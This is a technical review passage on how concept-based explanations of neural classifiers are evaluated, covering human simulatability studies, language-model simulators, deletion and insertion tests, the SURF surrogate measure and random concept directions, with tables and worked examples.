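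The three tasks were spotting a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, learning how a classifier tells fossil leaves apart (which is hard for non-experts), and understanding the mistakes of a classifier of kit foxes and red foxes. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
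| None (baseline) | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM heat maps | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| ACE concepts | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT concepts | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT concepts and heat maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

Fel and colleagues divide each result by the baseline and call the ratio utility. For the full CRAFT explanation, it is 94.5 / 61.6 = 1.53 with huskies and wolves, 1.15 with leaves and 0.87 with foxes. The gain with huskies and wolves is 33 points, and concept pictures alone account for 23 of them. With foxes, people who had studied the CRAFT explanation did worse than people who had seen none, and no method in the benchmark beat the baseline.

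In the fox result, the explanations may have described the classifier badly, or they may have described it correctly in terms of differences that people couldn't recognise in new pictures. A simulatability score can't distinguish these cases because it depends on both the quality of the explanation and the ability of the person using it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues devised a version in which people can use the explanation during the test. Participants tick the concepts they see in a photograph, and the interface uses those ticks to calculate a score for each of four scenes. They then guess which scene the model predicted. Because the scores depend on the participant's ticks and not on the model's, the explanation can't reveal the model's prediction.

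### Language models as stand-ins

Testing many concepts in detail with human predictions takes a lot of time. For *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people described two units and then predicted how strongly each unit would respond in different parts of ten pictures, giving 16 scores per picture. The two units took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 3,400 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 concepts.

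*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the people with language models to compare explanations of text classifiers. The language model first receives a description of the task and, in most conditions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. Each concept appears as a few words that activate it strongly, or as a label proposed by another language model. In some conditions, the model then receives example texts with the classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation of each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, which are given without explanations.

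The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, with four datasets, five classifiers and five ways of finding concepts. It covered 24,560 settings and cost about $7. One baseline gave no explanation, and the other treated the raw entries of the classifier's activations as concepts. Scores from different settings aren't comparable, so Poché and colleagues treated each setting as a vote on the order of the methods and ranked the methods by how many others each one beat.

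Non-negative matrix factorisation came first overall. SAEs and independent component analysis tied for second, ahead of both baselines. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, which capture as much variation as possible in a few directions, finished below the condition with no explanation.

Poché and colleagues repeated a smaller set of experiments with two Gemini models. Matrix factorisation ranked first with all three simulators, and their rankings differed only by swaps between adjacent methods, so the rank correlation between any two was at least 0.93. In this smaller set, however, raw activations did about as well as SAEs, so the advantage of SAEs over no concept search depends on which datasets and classifiers are used.

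The agreement shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one simulator, but people might still produce a different ranking, because language models trained on similar text may behave alike. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models and people gave correlated results, but acknowledge that they have no proof that this holds for their own ranking.

A language model can also predict a classifier's answers without learning anything about the classifier. One of the datasets consists of short biographies labelled by occupation. If the classifier is right for 90 per cent of them, a simulator that ignores the explanation and recognises each occupation will agree with the classifier 90 per cent of the time. Poché and colleagues found signs of this shortcut. Explanations made no detectable difference with the real class names, but clearly helped when the researchers replaced names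 such as "Surgeon" with "Class_0".

Anonymous class names make the shortcut harder but don't eliminate it. If the explanation links Class_0 to words such as "operation" and "hospital", the simulator can infer that Class_0 means surgeon and then use prior knowledge of surgeons. The explanation may then reveal only what the label means, and nothing else about the classifier. Texts that the classifier gets wrong would be more informative, because a simulator that simply recognises the true occupation will mispredict the classifier's output on them.

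An automatic judge's accuracy can also depend on the order of the options. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave one an intruder test with five stretches of protein sequence, each with some positions highlighted. The judge's accuracy was 28 per cent when the intruder came first in the list and 40 per cent when it came last. Researchers therefore need to vary the order, as *CRAFT* did for its human participants. A control in the protein experiment that used only the positions of the highlights scored 20.4 per cent, against 20 per cent for guessing, so those positions alone revealed almost nothing about which sequence was the intruder.

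### Prediction and cause

Intruder and forced-choice tests can support the claim that a concept is interpretable, meaning that its examples share something visible and that people can anticipate what will activate it. Neither test uses the network's class prediction. Simulatability tests do, but people can predict an output correctly from something that did not cause it.

The ibis network from the earlier example relies on the mudflat, but its explanation names the curved beak. If every ibis in the test photographs stands on mud, a person who looks for curved beaks will correctly predict the network's label, "ibis", each time. Adding photographs of ibises on lawns would show that the explanation is unfaithful, because the person would predict "ibis" and the network would not. Another unfaithful explanation might still pass if it named something that accompanies the real cause in all the new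 photographs too.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) added an intervention to the forced-choice task. In more than 12,000 trials, most of them with 323 crowd workers, people saw two copies of a picture, each with a different area covered, and chose the one that would change a unit's activation less. This tests whether people understand which parts of a picture drive the unit, not whether the unit drives the class score. Pardyl and colleagues similarly caution that their own concepts may look coherent and still encode a spurious correlation. To find out whether a concept affects the output, a researcher has to change its activation inside the network and measure the effect on the class score, which requires no human viewer.

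## Can faithfulness to the model's output be tested with no concept labels?

Faithfulness to the model's output can be tested without concept labels because the test compares the explanation with that output, which anyone who can run the model can obtain. One forward pass (a single run of an image through the network) gives the logits for all classes in a fraction of a second.

Researchers can compare an explanation with the model's output by changing the concepts and measuring how the output changes, or by leaving the network alone and trying to calculate its output from the explanation.

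### Deleting and inserting concepts

Suppose the ibis network's logit is exactly the weighted sum from the first example, 4.5, with 3 points from the beak and 1.5 from the wing. In a deletion test, an experimenter sets the score of the explanation's top-ranked concept to zero, runs the remaining layers and records the new logit, then deletes the next concept as well, and so on until none remain. If the explanation ranks the beak first, the logit goes from 4.5 to 1.5 to 0, which averages 2. If it wrongly ranks the wing first, the logit goes from 4.5 to 3 to 0, which averages 2.5. Researchers usually plot the logit against the number of concepts deleted and report the area under the curve, where a smaller area means a better ranking.

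An insertion test starts with every concept at zero and restores them in order of importance, so a larger area under the curve is better. The two tests always agree with a weighted sum, but they can disagree when concepts are redundant. If the network recognises an ibis equally well from the beak alone or the wing alone, deleting the beak changes nothing, but inserting only the beak restores the whole logit. Deletion therefore tests whether a concept is necessary when the others are present, and insertion tests whether it is sufficient without them.

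Alshami and colleagues use both tests to measure what they call output completeness. For each class, they rank the concepts by setting one at a time to zero and averaging the absolute change in the true class's logit over the pictures of that class. They then delete or restore concepts in that order and record the model's accuracy at each step. The procedure needs class labels but no concept labels.

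On CUB, the concept embedding model has a deletion area of 0.47, while the other five supervised models have areas between 0.07 and 0.11. Alshami and colleagues conclude that the embedding model spreads its evidence over many concepts, and that hard models, which pass on yes-or-no values, rely on fewer concepts than soft ones. The areas support the second conclusion only on CUB. On PartImageNet, the hard models have areas of about 0.01, but they start with only 9 or 10 per cent accuracy, so their accuracy can't fall far. Dividing each area by the starting accuracy gives 0.08 to 0.11 for the hard models and 0.09 for the original CBM, which is soft. On Pascal-Part, the same division gives 0.22 to 0.27 for the hard models and 0.14 for the original CBM, which reverses the order.

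A steep deletion curve isn't always a sign of a faithful explanation, because steepness also depends on how many concepts the model uses. A model that uses fifty concepts should lose accuracy slowly as they are deleted, even when the explanation faithfully lists all fifty. The areas under the curves can therefore show which of two explanations ranks the concepts better only if both explain the same model.

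In the unsupervised CBMs that Alshami and colleagues tested, accuracy usually collapsed after a few concepts were deleted. It declined more slowly for one model, CFM, on CUB and PartImageNet, which they again attribute to widely spread evidence. The slower decline may also be due to their ranking concepts by class. CFM uses roughly 6,500 concepts on CUB, but only about 95 are active in an average picture. A concept that matters for a class may therefore be inactive in many of that class's pictures, where deleting it has no effect.

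### What counts as deleting a concept

Almost every method that Kumar and Ahuja reviewed has its own version of the deletion test. ACE greys out the image region that contains the concept. MCD, which represents a concept by several directions instead of one, fills the region with computer-generated content. CDISCO, which finds its directions with singular value decomposition, has one test that greys out pixels and another that sets some of the network's weights to zero. CRAFT sets the concept score to zero and rebuilds the activations from the remaining scores. Kumar and Ahuja found no comparison between these tests, so good results on different tests can't be compared.

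They have two objections to all such tests. One is that nobody knows how to remove a concept completely without disturbing others. Suppose that the directions for "curved beak" and "long legs" both have length one and a cosine of 0.6, and that a picture's activations are the sum of the two. The "long legs" score is then 1.6, and removing the component along the "curved beak" direction lowers it to 0.64. The other objection is that a score of zero may not represent a concept's absence. If a concept's score is around 10 in pictures that lack the concept, a score of 0 is unusual. A more accurate method replaces the score with many plausible values and averages the resulting outputs, but Kumar and Ahuja note that this takes a great deal of computation.

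Kumar and Ahuja also object that deletion can produce inputs unlike any the network has seen. The network's response to a bird with a grey rectangle for a head may reveal little about how it handles real birds. They cite work in which researchers hid a model's dependence on certain features by altering its behaviour on unrealistic inputs, while the model still used those features for realistic ones. For these reasons, they consider deletion tests unreliable and don't use them.

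The second objection is strong against replacing pixels with grey or changing early layers, but weak against changing the final layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the final layer's activations, so removing part of them changes the logit by exactly the weighted value of that part, however unusual the remaining activations are. It is still hard to choose what to remove, because the directions for two concepts can overlap in the final layer too.

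### Fairer deletion tests

A drop in accuracy also needs a baseline, because removing almost anything from a network may harm it. The experimenter can delete the same number of randomly chosen concepts and repeat this many times. Suppose accuracy falls from 80 to 30 per cent without the five top-ranked concepts. If it falls only to 75 per cent without five random ones, the ranking has found something important, but if it falls to 35 per cent, most of the drop is general damage. The random concepts should be about as active in the picture as the top-ranked ones, because deleting inactive concepts does nothing and would make almost any ranking look good by comparison.

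Another improvement is to make the deletion more natural. HU-MCD, a successor to MCD, runs the network as if the picture had an irregular shape, so the deleted region has less influence on the result. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses similar masking at every layer to compute the activations of cut-out regions, because surrounding a region with a flat colour creates artificial edges.

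ConEx's developers also tested their method on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds whose beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails can be changed separately. Changing a part provides a reference value for how much it matters to the network. A program generates the birds, so nobody has to annotate the parts, but the results may not carry over to photographs. ConEx beat five heat-map methods by small margins. It scored 0.78 against 0.76 for the best rival on covering all the important parts, and 0.64 against 0.61 on covering only important parts.

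Elisha and colleagues also ran concept deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. With a ResNet-50, the deletion area was 8.7 for ConEx, 9.6 for MCD, 10.8 for ACE and 11.3 for ICE, a method that finds concepts by matrix factorisation. The insertion test ranked the methods in the same order. These areas rank the four methods but don't show how faithful the best one is, because nobody knows what area a perfect explanation of this network would have.

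### Swapping concepts between real pictures

An experimenter can replace a concept score with the score from another picture instead of setting it to zero. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) did this with a deepfake detector, a network that classifies pictures of faces as real or fake. They describe the activations for each picture as a neutral base plus 16 concept directions, each multiplied by a coefficient that measures how far the picture departs from neutral on that concept. They then combined the base from one picture with the coefficients from another and ran the remaining layers on the result.

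If the concepts drive the decision, a picture given another picture's coefficients should also get that picture's prediction. This happened in 87.34 per cent of cases. But with only two classes, many pairs of pictures have the same prediction before the swap, so they can match afterwards even if the swap has no effect. If half the pairs already matched, and all of those still matched after the swap, then the swap changed the prediction as expected in about 75 per cent of the other pairs.

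The swap could work even if the 16 concepts were no better than other directions. Activations at this layer vary mainly along about 25 directions, so almost any 16 of them might carry much of what distinguishes one face from another. Swapping 16 random directions from the same set would show how much the result depends on the particular concepts. The hybrid activations may also be unnatural, because a real face might never combine that base with those coefficients.

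In a second test, Vanian and colleagues added or removed selected concepts to correct the detector's mistakes, and succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the concepts can change the output, but it is weak evidence that they caused the mistakes, because a large enough push towards "fake" should flip a two-class decision regardless of what caused the original one.

### Blacking out parts of the picture

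An experimenter can also change the picture and look only at the concept scores. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audited scores for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in 40 photographs of the retina. One set of scores came from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and the other from a vision-language model that answered a fixed prompt. The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 versions with different regions blacked out.

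They then trained a surrogate, XGBoost, to predict the change in each concept score from which regions were missing. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees. It accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in MedSAM's scores and 51 per cent of the variation in the vision-language model's.

Mollapour and colleagues also tested whether a concept's score changed more when more of its own evidence was missing. For the vision-language model, the correlation for blood vessels was between 0.58 and 0.71 and was statistically significant in all four datasets. The correlations for lesions and the optic disc were not significant in any dataset. For MedSAM, the correlation was significant in three of the twelve combinations of concept and dataset, or four when the altered pictures were weighted differently.

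The study includes no diagnostic classifier, so these correlations are evidence about grounding but not about output faithfulness. Blacked-out regions are also clearly the kind of unnatural input that Kumar and Ahuja object to.

### Calculating the output from the explanation

Surrogate tests avoid unnatural inputs, because the experimenter needs only ordinary pictures and their explanations.

In ICE's test, as Kumar and Ahuja describe it, the experimenter converts the activations into concept scores, rebuilds the activations from those scores, and feeds the rebuilt activations to the original final layer. This gives a new logit ŷ for the true class, whose original logit is y. The experimenter then calculates the average of |y − ŷ| / |y| over the test images and the share of images for which the top class stays the same.

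ConceptSHAP, which searches for directions that preserve the model's accuracy, uses a small trained neural network to turn concept scores back into activations. Its completeness score is

(accuracy with rebuilt activations − accuracy of guessing) / (model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

If these accuracies are 76, 95 and 1 per cent, completeness is 75 / 94 ≈ 0.80. The formula compares accuracies instead of individual predictions, so if the model and the surrogate are both right 80 per cent of the time, completeness is 1, even though they may disagree on as many as 40 per cent of the pictures.

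Many people who train SAEs measure reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. This is a poor measure of how much the output changes. Suppose two activations enter a logit with weights of 2 and 0. An error of 0.5 in the first changes the logit by 1, while the same error in the second doesn't change it, yet the reconstruction error is the same in both cases.

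Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be simple, because it stands for the calculation a reader does to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should also use every part of the explanation, and the comparison should cover all the classes. The ICE and ConceptSHAP tests do not use the importance weights, so replacing every weight with a random number would not change the result.

Their own measure, SURF, uses the weighted sum from the ibis example. For class i, the surrogate's logit is

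ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ sᵢₖ

where sᵢₖ is the score of concept k in the explanation of class i, and αᵢₖ is its importance. SURF has two errors. The logit error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all classes. The probability error is

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where p and p̂ are the probabilities calculated from the two sets of logits. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes.

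An invented example with three classes shows how these errors differ from agreement on the top class:

| | Ibis | Curlew | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Surrogate's logit | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Model's probability | 0.926 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Surrogate's probability | 0.783 | 0.193 | 0.024 |

The network and the explanation rank the three birds in the same order, with the ibis first. ICE's measures would give perfect agreement on the top class and, if the bird is an ibis, a relative error of 10 per cent. But the logit error is (0.4 + 1.2 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.67, and the probability error is about 0.15. The explanation gives the curlew about four times the probability that the network does, which matters to anyone asking why the network preferred an ibis to a curlew.

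Logit error and probability error can each mislead when used alone. If a surrogate adds 5 to every logit, the logit error is 5, but the probabilities match the network's exactly. If the network is almost certain of one class, the probability error can be tiny even when the surrogate's logits for the other classes are badly wrong.

### Random explanations as a sanity check

Kumar and Ahuja tested the surrogates on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a set of images in 101 classes. The perfect explanation copies the network's final layer. It has one concept per class, with the direction of the class's weight vector and an importance equal to the vector's length. In the next setting, they kept the directions but drew the importances at random between 0 and 1. In the last, they also drew the directions at random.

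A sound measure of error should be zero for the perfect explanation and increase with each step. The table shows top-class agreement followed by the probability error, averaged over ten runs.

| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

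Only SURF passes. ICE's surrogate doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's surrogate gives its best result when the explanation is pure noise, apparently because the trained network learned to recover the class from meaningless scores. Its logit error of 168 in that setting reveals the problem, which is a good reason to measure both errors.

The check somewhat favours SURF. The perfect explanation is a weighted sum, so SURF's surrogate repeats the final layer's calculation and can't fail the check. ConceptSHAP's poor result for the perfect explanation may partly reflect unsuccessful training, since a two-layer network could in principle pass such scores through. When Kumar and Ahuja trained this network to reduce the logit error instead, its top class matched the model's about 6 per cent of the time in all three settings.

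### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven unsupervised methods on the same network. Each method found five concepts per class, except the SAE, which shared 505 concepts across all classes. The last row repeats the fully random explanation from the sanity check. Rank correlation measures how well the surrogate reproduces the network's ranking of the classes.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
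|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.37 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.15 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.15 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.07 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.01 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

The SAE is the most faithful method, but even its surrogate puts almost a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT's explanations lead to the right top class 90.6 per cent of the time, but their probability error is 0.878, about the same as for random numbers. Four of the seven methods have a larger logit error than the random explanation.

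Kumar and Ahuja blame two features of these methods. Most look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, so the scores of ibis concepts on a picture of a chair may mean very little. Most also don't try to reproduce the logits. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can reproduce them only with a leftover term that has no interpretation and that users never see.

Part of the error may come from mismatched units. SURF multiplies concept scores by importances to get logits, but ICE's importances are TCAV scores, which are shares between 0 and 1, and CRAFT's are sensitivity indices. Neither kind of importance is meant to be used as a weight in a sum. For MCD and HU-MCD, which did better, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the final layer's weights, so the units were already right. Mismatched units can't explain all of the error, because multiplying all the surrogate's logits by the same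 positive number would leave the rank correlation unchanged, and that correlation is below 0.1 for ICE and CRAFT. Their explanations identify the winning class but give almost no information about the order of the other classes.

The other experiments gave similar results, with some exceptions. For a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, the SAE explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO's. Kumar and Ahuja report that the network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years. On VGG11, another image classifier, the SAE had the lowest logit error (0.47) but a probability error of 0.57, and it agreed with the network on the top class only 62 per cent of the time.

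As concepts were added, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the errors. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. The researchers who introduced HU-MCD had used a deletion test to argue that it is more faithful than MCD, but under SURF it is more faithful only when both methods find few concepts.

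All these results concern the final layer, where the network computes a weighted sum. In earlier layers, the relation between concepts and output is non-linear, and SURF doesn't apply. The main comparison also allows only five concepts per class, while 10 is usual for ICE and 25 for CRAFT. The choice of a linear surrogate also rules out some explanations that are easy to understand. For example, no weighted sum of the beak and wing scores can exactly express "ibis, but only if the beak is curved and the wing is red". A more flexible surrogate could, but ConceptSHAP's result with random directions shows that such a surrogate can easily make a meaningless explanation look faithful.

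### Explanations that add up by construction

FaCT, the model by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, avoids the need for a separate surrogate. It uses B-cos layers, which have no constant terms and multiply each weighted sum by a measure of how well the input lines up with the weights:

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

Here w is a weight vector of length one, x is the input, and B is a fixed number. For any particular picture, the cosine is just a number, so the layer acts as a plain weighted sum. A chain of such layers does too. FaCT places an SAE without constant terms inside the network, and the later layers receive only what the SAE rebuilds. Each logit is therefore exactly

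logit = Σₖ wₖ(u) uₖ

where uₖ is the activation of concept k, and its weight wₖ(u) depends on the picture. Each term in the sum is one concept's contribution. (The full formula also adds up the positions in the picture.)

The sum is exact for the network with the SAE inside it, which differs slightly from the original network. Adding the SAE lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points, but the two networks can still give different answers for the same picture. Someone who wants to explain the original network still has to compare the two networks' outputs.

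Contributions that add up exactly to the output can also misrepresent the effect of removing a concept. For example, in a single B-cos layer with B = 2 and weights (1, 0), two concepts with activations 3 and 4 give a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 3/5, so the output is 1.8. The first concept contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. Deleting the second concept, however, raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, an increase of 1.2.

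Deletion tests are therefore still useful for FaCT. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their contribution and compared the results with deletion in the orders given by older importance measures, including the sensitivity indices that CRAFT uses. The top logit and the accuracy both fell faster with FaCT's order, especially in earlier layers. In one early layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small group of concepts contributes to every decision. When the researchers protected that group from deletion, FaCT's order still did better than the others. Concepts that contribute to every decision may be hard to describe because they don't separate pictures with some property from pictures without it.

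*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different model with the same additive property, partly because an ordinary CBM with enough concepts can be accurate even when its concept layer is random. The model scores each concept once from the picture and once from the class name, multiplies the two scores, and adds up the largest products. Limited to about five concepts per prediction, it averaged 71 per cent accuracy on four benchmarks. Here too, a concept's contribution depends on the other concepts, because the model divides the products by the norms of the two sets of scores.

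None of these tests uses a concept's name, so an explanation can pass them with concepts that nobody can name. For example, the perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's sanity check reproduces every logit, and deleting a class's only concept removes all the evidence for that class. But a reader learns only that the network chose "ibis" because the picture scored high on the ibis direction, not whether that direction stands for the beak, the wing or the mudflat.

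## Can one tell without human labels whether a concept means what its name says?

Task accuracy, the share of pictures for which a model predicts the right class, doesn't show whether concepts mean what their names say, because a concept layer made of random numbers can give nearly the same accuracy. A post-hoc CBM could therefore identify birds from scores named "curved beak" and "red wing" even if those scores don't detect beaks or wings.

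### Random concept layers

Schmalwasser and colleagues built post-hoc CBMs with random concept directions. They drew each direction from a normal distribution, scaled it to length one and froze it, so only the final linear classifier was trained. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier trained directly on the activations. Models with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. Results were similar on CUB, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset.

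Random directions work because they preserve the information in the activations, and the classifier can learn to undo them. Suppose a network has just two activations, a₁ and a₂, and its ibis logit is 2a₁ + a₂. Two arbitrary directions give the scores

c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂

These scores determine the activations, since a₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂)/3 and a₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/3. Substituting these into the logit gives c₁ + c₂. If somebody names the scores "curved beak" and "red wing", the explanation for every ibis will be its beak and wing, and the model will be as accurate as the original network.

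Schmalwasser and colleagues give a general version of this construction. They assume that the activations, although they consist of d numbers, all lie in a flat subspace with only m dimensions. Each activation vector is then a = Uz, where the columns of U span the subspace and z is a list of m coordinates. A random matrix P with K rows turns the activations into K concept scores, c = σ(Pa), where σ is a function that can be inverted, such as tanh. Inverting σ gives

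σ⁻¹(c) = Pa = PUz

The matrix PU has K rows and m columns. If K is at least m, its columns are linearly independent with probability 1, so its pseudoinverse (PU)† recovers z exactly. If the original classifier is softmax(Wa), the classifier

h(c) = softmax(W U (PU)† σ⁻¹(c))

makes the same prediction for every picture, using concepts that mean nothing.

An earlier theorem doesn't need the flat subspace. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that k random directions can approximate any linear classifier on d activations with an expected squared error of at most

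λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where w is the classifier's weight vector and λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The bound reaches zero at k = d. It doesn't explain why far fewer directions often suffice. With 112 random concepts and the 512 activations of a ResNet-18, for example, the bound is only about a fifth lower than with no concepts at all.

This is probably because real activations vary mainly along a few dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for curved surfaces, under which the number of random directions needed to nearly preserve all distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m but only with the logarithm of d. A sufficiently flexible classifier could then undo the projection. This argument depends on the activations lying on or near such a surface, which experiments support for common datasets but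 nobody has proved in general.

Undoing a random projection usually requires combining many scores, so limiting the number of concepts makes it harder. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same "number of effective concepts", such as five. This makes task accuracy more informative, but it still doesn't test the names, because five units that each recognise a group of related species would do very well under this limit regardless of their names.

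### Taking the names literally

To test the concepts themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. Since a program draws the pictures, the true concepts are known. They trained a small network on pictures with several objects, froze it, and then built post-hoc CBMs for a new task, sorting pictures of single objects into 36 classes.

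They learned the concept directions from four sets of pictures with correct labels. One set came from the task itself. Two others showed several objects per picture; in one set all the objects had the concept, and in the other at least one did. The last set showed abstract patterns that had the concept but looked quite different from the task pictures.

Each model had a trained classifier, which the researchers also replaced with a fixed rule that applies the concept names literally, so high scores for "red", "striped" and "square" lead to the answer "red striped square". This literal classifier can't learn to compensate for wrong names.

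| Concept pictures | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Literal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The trained classifier is 100 per cent accurate in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show that anything is wrong. When the concepts are learned from abstract patterns, the literal classifier is right only 21 per cent of the time.

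The 77 per cent concept accuracy in that row is also worse than it looks. The 36 classes would fit all the combinations of four shapes, three colours and three textures. If so, each picture has three of the ten concepts, and a model that marked every concept absent would be right 70 per cent of the time.

In the second row, concept accuracy is only 70 per cent, although the literal classifier is almost perfect. The threshold is probably the reason. The learned directions were nearly the same as the correct ones, with an average cosine of 0.97, but a single red object may get a lower "red" score than the many red objects in the training pictures, and so fall below the threshold. If the literal classifier picks the colour with the highest score, it still gets the right answer. Concept accuracy alone can therefore understate how well a direction matches its name.

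Leakage scores don't reveal wrong names either. By one such score, calculated for the trained classifiers, the model that learned perfect concepts from task pictures leaked more (0.56) than the one that used abstract patterns (0.41).

The literal classifier itself needs class labels and a rule linking concepts to classes, but not concept labels for individual pictures. In Elements, the rule follows from how the classes are defined. For birds, a field guide could supply a rough rule. But a model that recognises the species and outputs its usual attributes would pass this test easily, so the test can reveal wrong names in a bird model but can't confirm right ones.

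### Comparing two sets of pictures

The abstract patterns had correct labels, so the concept errors came from the difference between the patterns and the task pictures. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring this difference with a classifier that tries to tell the two sets apart from their activations. If it is wrong in a share ε of test cases, the estimated divergence between the sets is

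d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

The divergence is 0 for guessing (ε = 0.5) and 2 for perfect separation. The only labels required are those marking which set each picture came from.

The divergence matters because of a bound from research on domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and work on another:

error on task ≤ error on concept pictures + ½d + sampling term + λ

The sampling term depends on the number of pictures and the flexibility of the projection. It is the same for all the concept sets compared if the sets are the same size and the projections have the same form. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single projection can achieve on the two sets.

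Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because they assume that the two sets differ only in their pictures, not in what the concept means. That isn't quite enough to make λ small. People may understand "striped" the same way in both sets while the network encodes striped patterns and striped objects in different directions. No linear projection then detects both well, and λ is large. If the network has discarded the shape of the beak, λ is also large for "curved beak", whatever pictures one uses.

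The bound also guarantees very little when the divergence is high. If the classifier is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the divergence is 1.8, and the bound allows the error to rise by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A high divergence is therefore a warning that the error may be large, but it doesn't show that it is, because the two sets may differ in something harmless, such as background colour.

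The warning worked well on Elements. Across all pairings of the four sets, the divergence correlated above 0.9 with the generalisation error, which is the difference between a projection's error on the new pictures and its error on pictures like those it learned from. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the test with CUB and Broden, a collection of pictures with concept labels, and found a correlation above 0.85. This second result adds little because two datasets give only four pairings, two of which pair a dataset with itself.

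The design of the CUB test may also have strengthened the correlation. For each concept, the positive examples came from one dataset and the negative examples from the other. A classifier for "beak" could then succeed in training by telling Broden pictures from CUB pictures, and the easier that is, the worse the classifier would do later. The test is realistic, because anyone who trains concept directions this way has the same problem, but the correlation might be lower if the positive and negative examples came from the same dataset.

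A low divergence does not show that the names are right. Swapping the names "curved beak" and "red wing" would not change the divergence averaged over the concepts. Mislabelled pictures from the task itself would have a divergence near zero.

### Random and systematic mistakes in machine-made labels

Labelling the task pictures with another model avoids the mismatch between datasets. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, can do this by measuring how similar a picture is to a phrase such as "curved beak". Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text, draws a box around whatever matches the phrase, and a box with high enough confidence counts as a label. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, can answer yes or no when asked whether the phrase fits the picture.

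All these labellers make mistakes, but the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Suppose a labeller flips a quarter of the labels at random. It then labels 75 per cent of the striped pictures and 25 per cent of the others "striped". A classifier that learns these proportions and answers "yes" whenever the probability of that label is above one half gets every picture right. It agrees with only 75 per cent of its training labels, because the other 25 per cent are wrong.

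Schmalwasser and colleagues observed almost exactly this on Elements. The first column of the table shows how often each projection agreed with the labels it learned from. DINOv3 is another image model, used here in the same way as CLIP.

| Source of labels | Agreement with training labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Literal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
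| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Of these four figures, only concept accuracy requires true concept labels. The trained classifier's accuracy is nearly constant. The literal classifier reveals a problem with all three machine labellers, but only because concepts define the Elements classes. Agreement with the training labels is misleading, since DINOv3 has the highest agreement but one of the lowest concept accuracies. A concept's agreement score goes up when it reproduces mistakes in the machine-made labels it was trained on.

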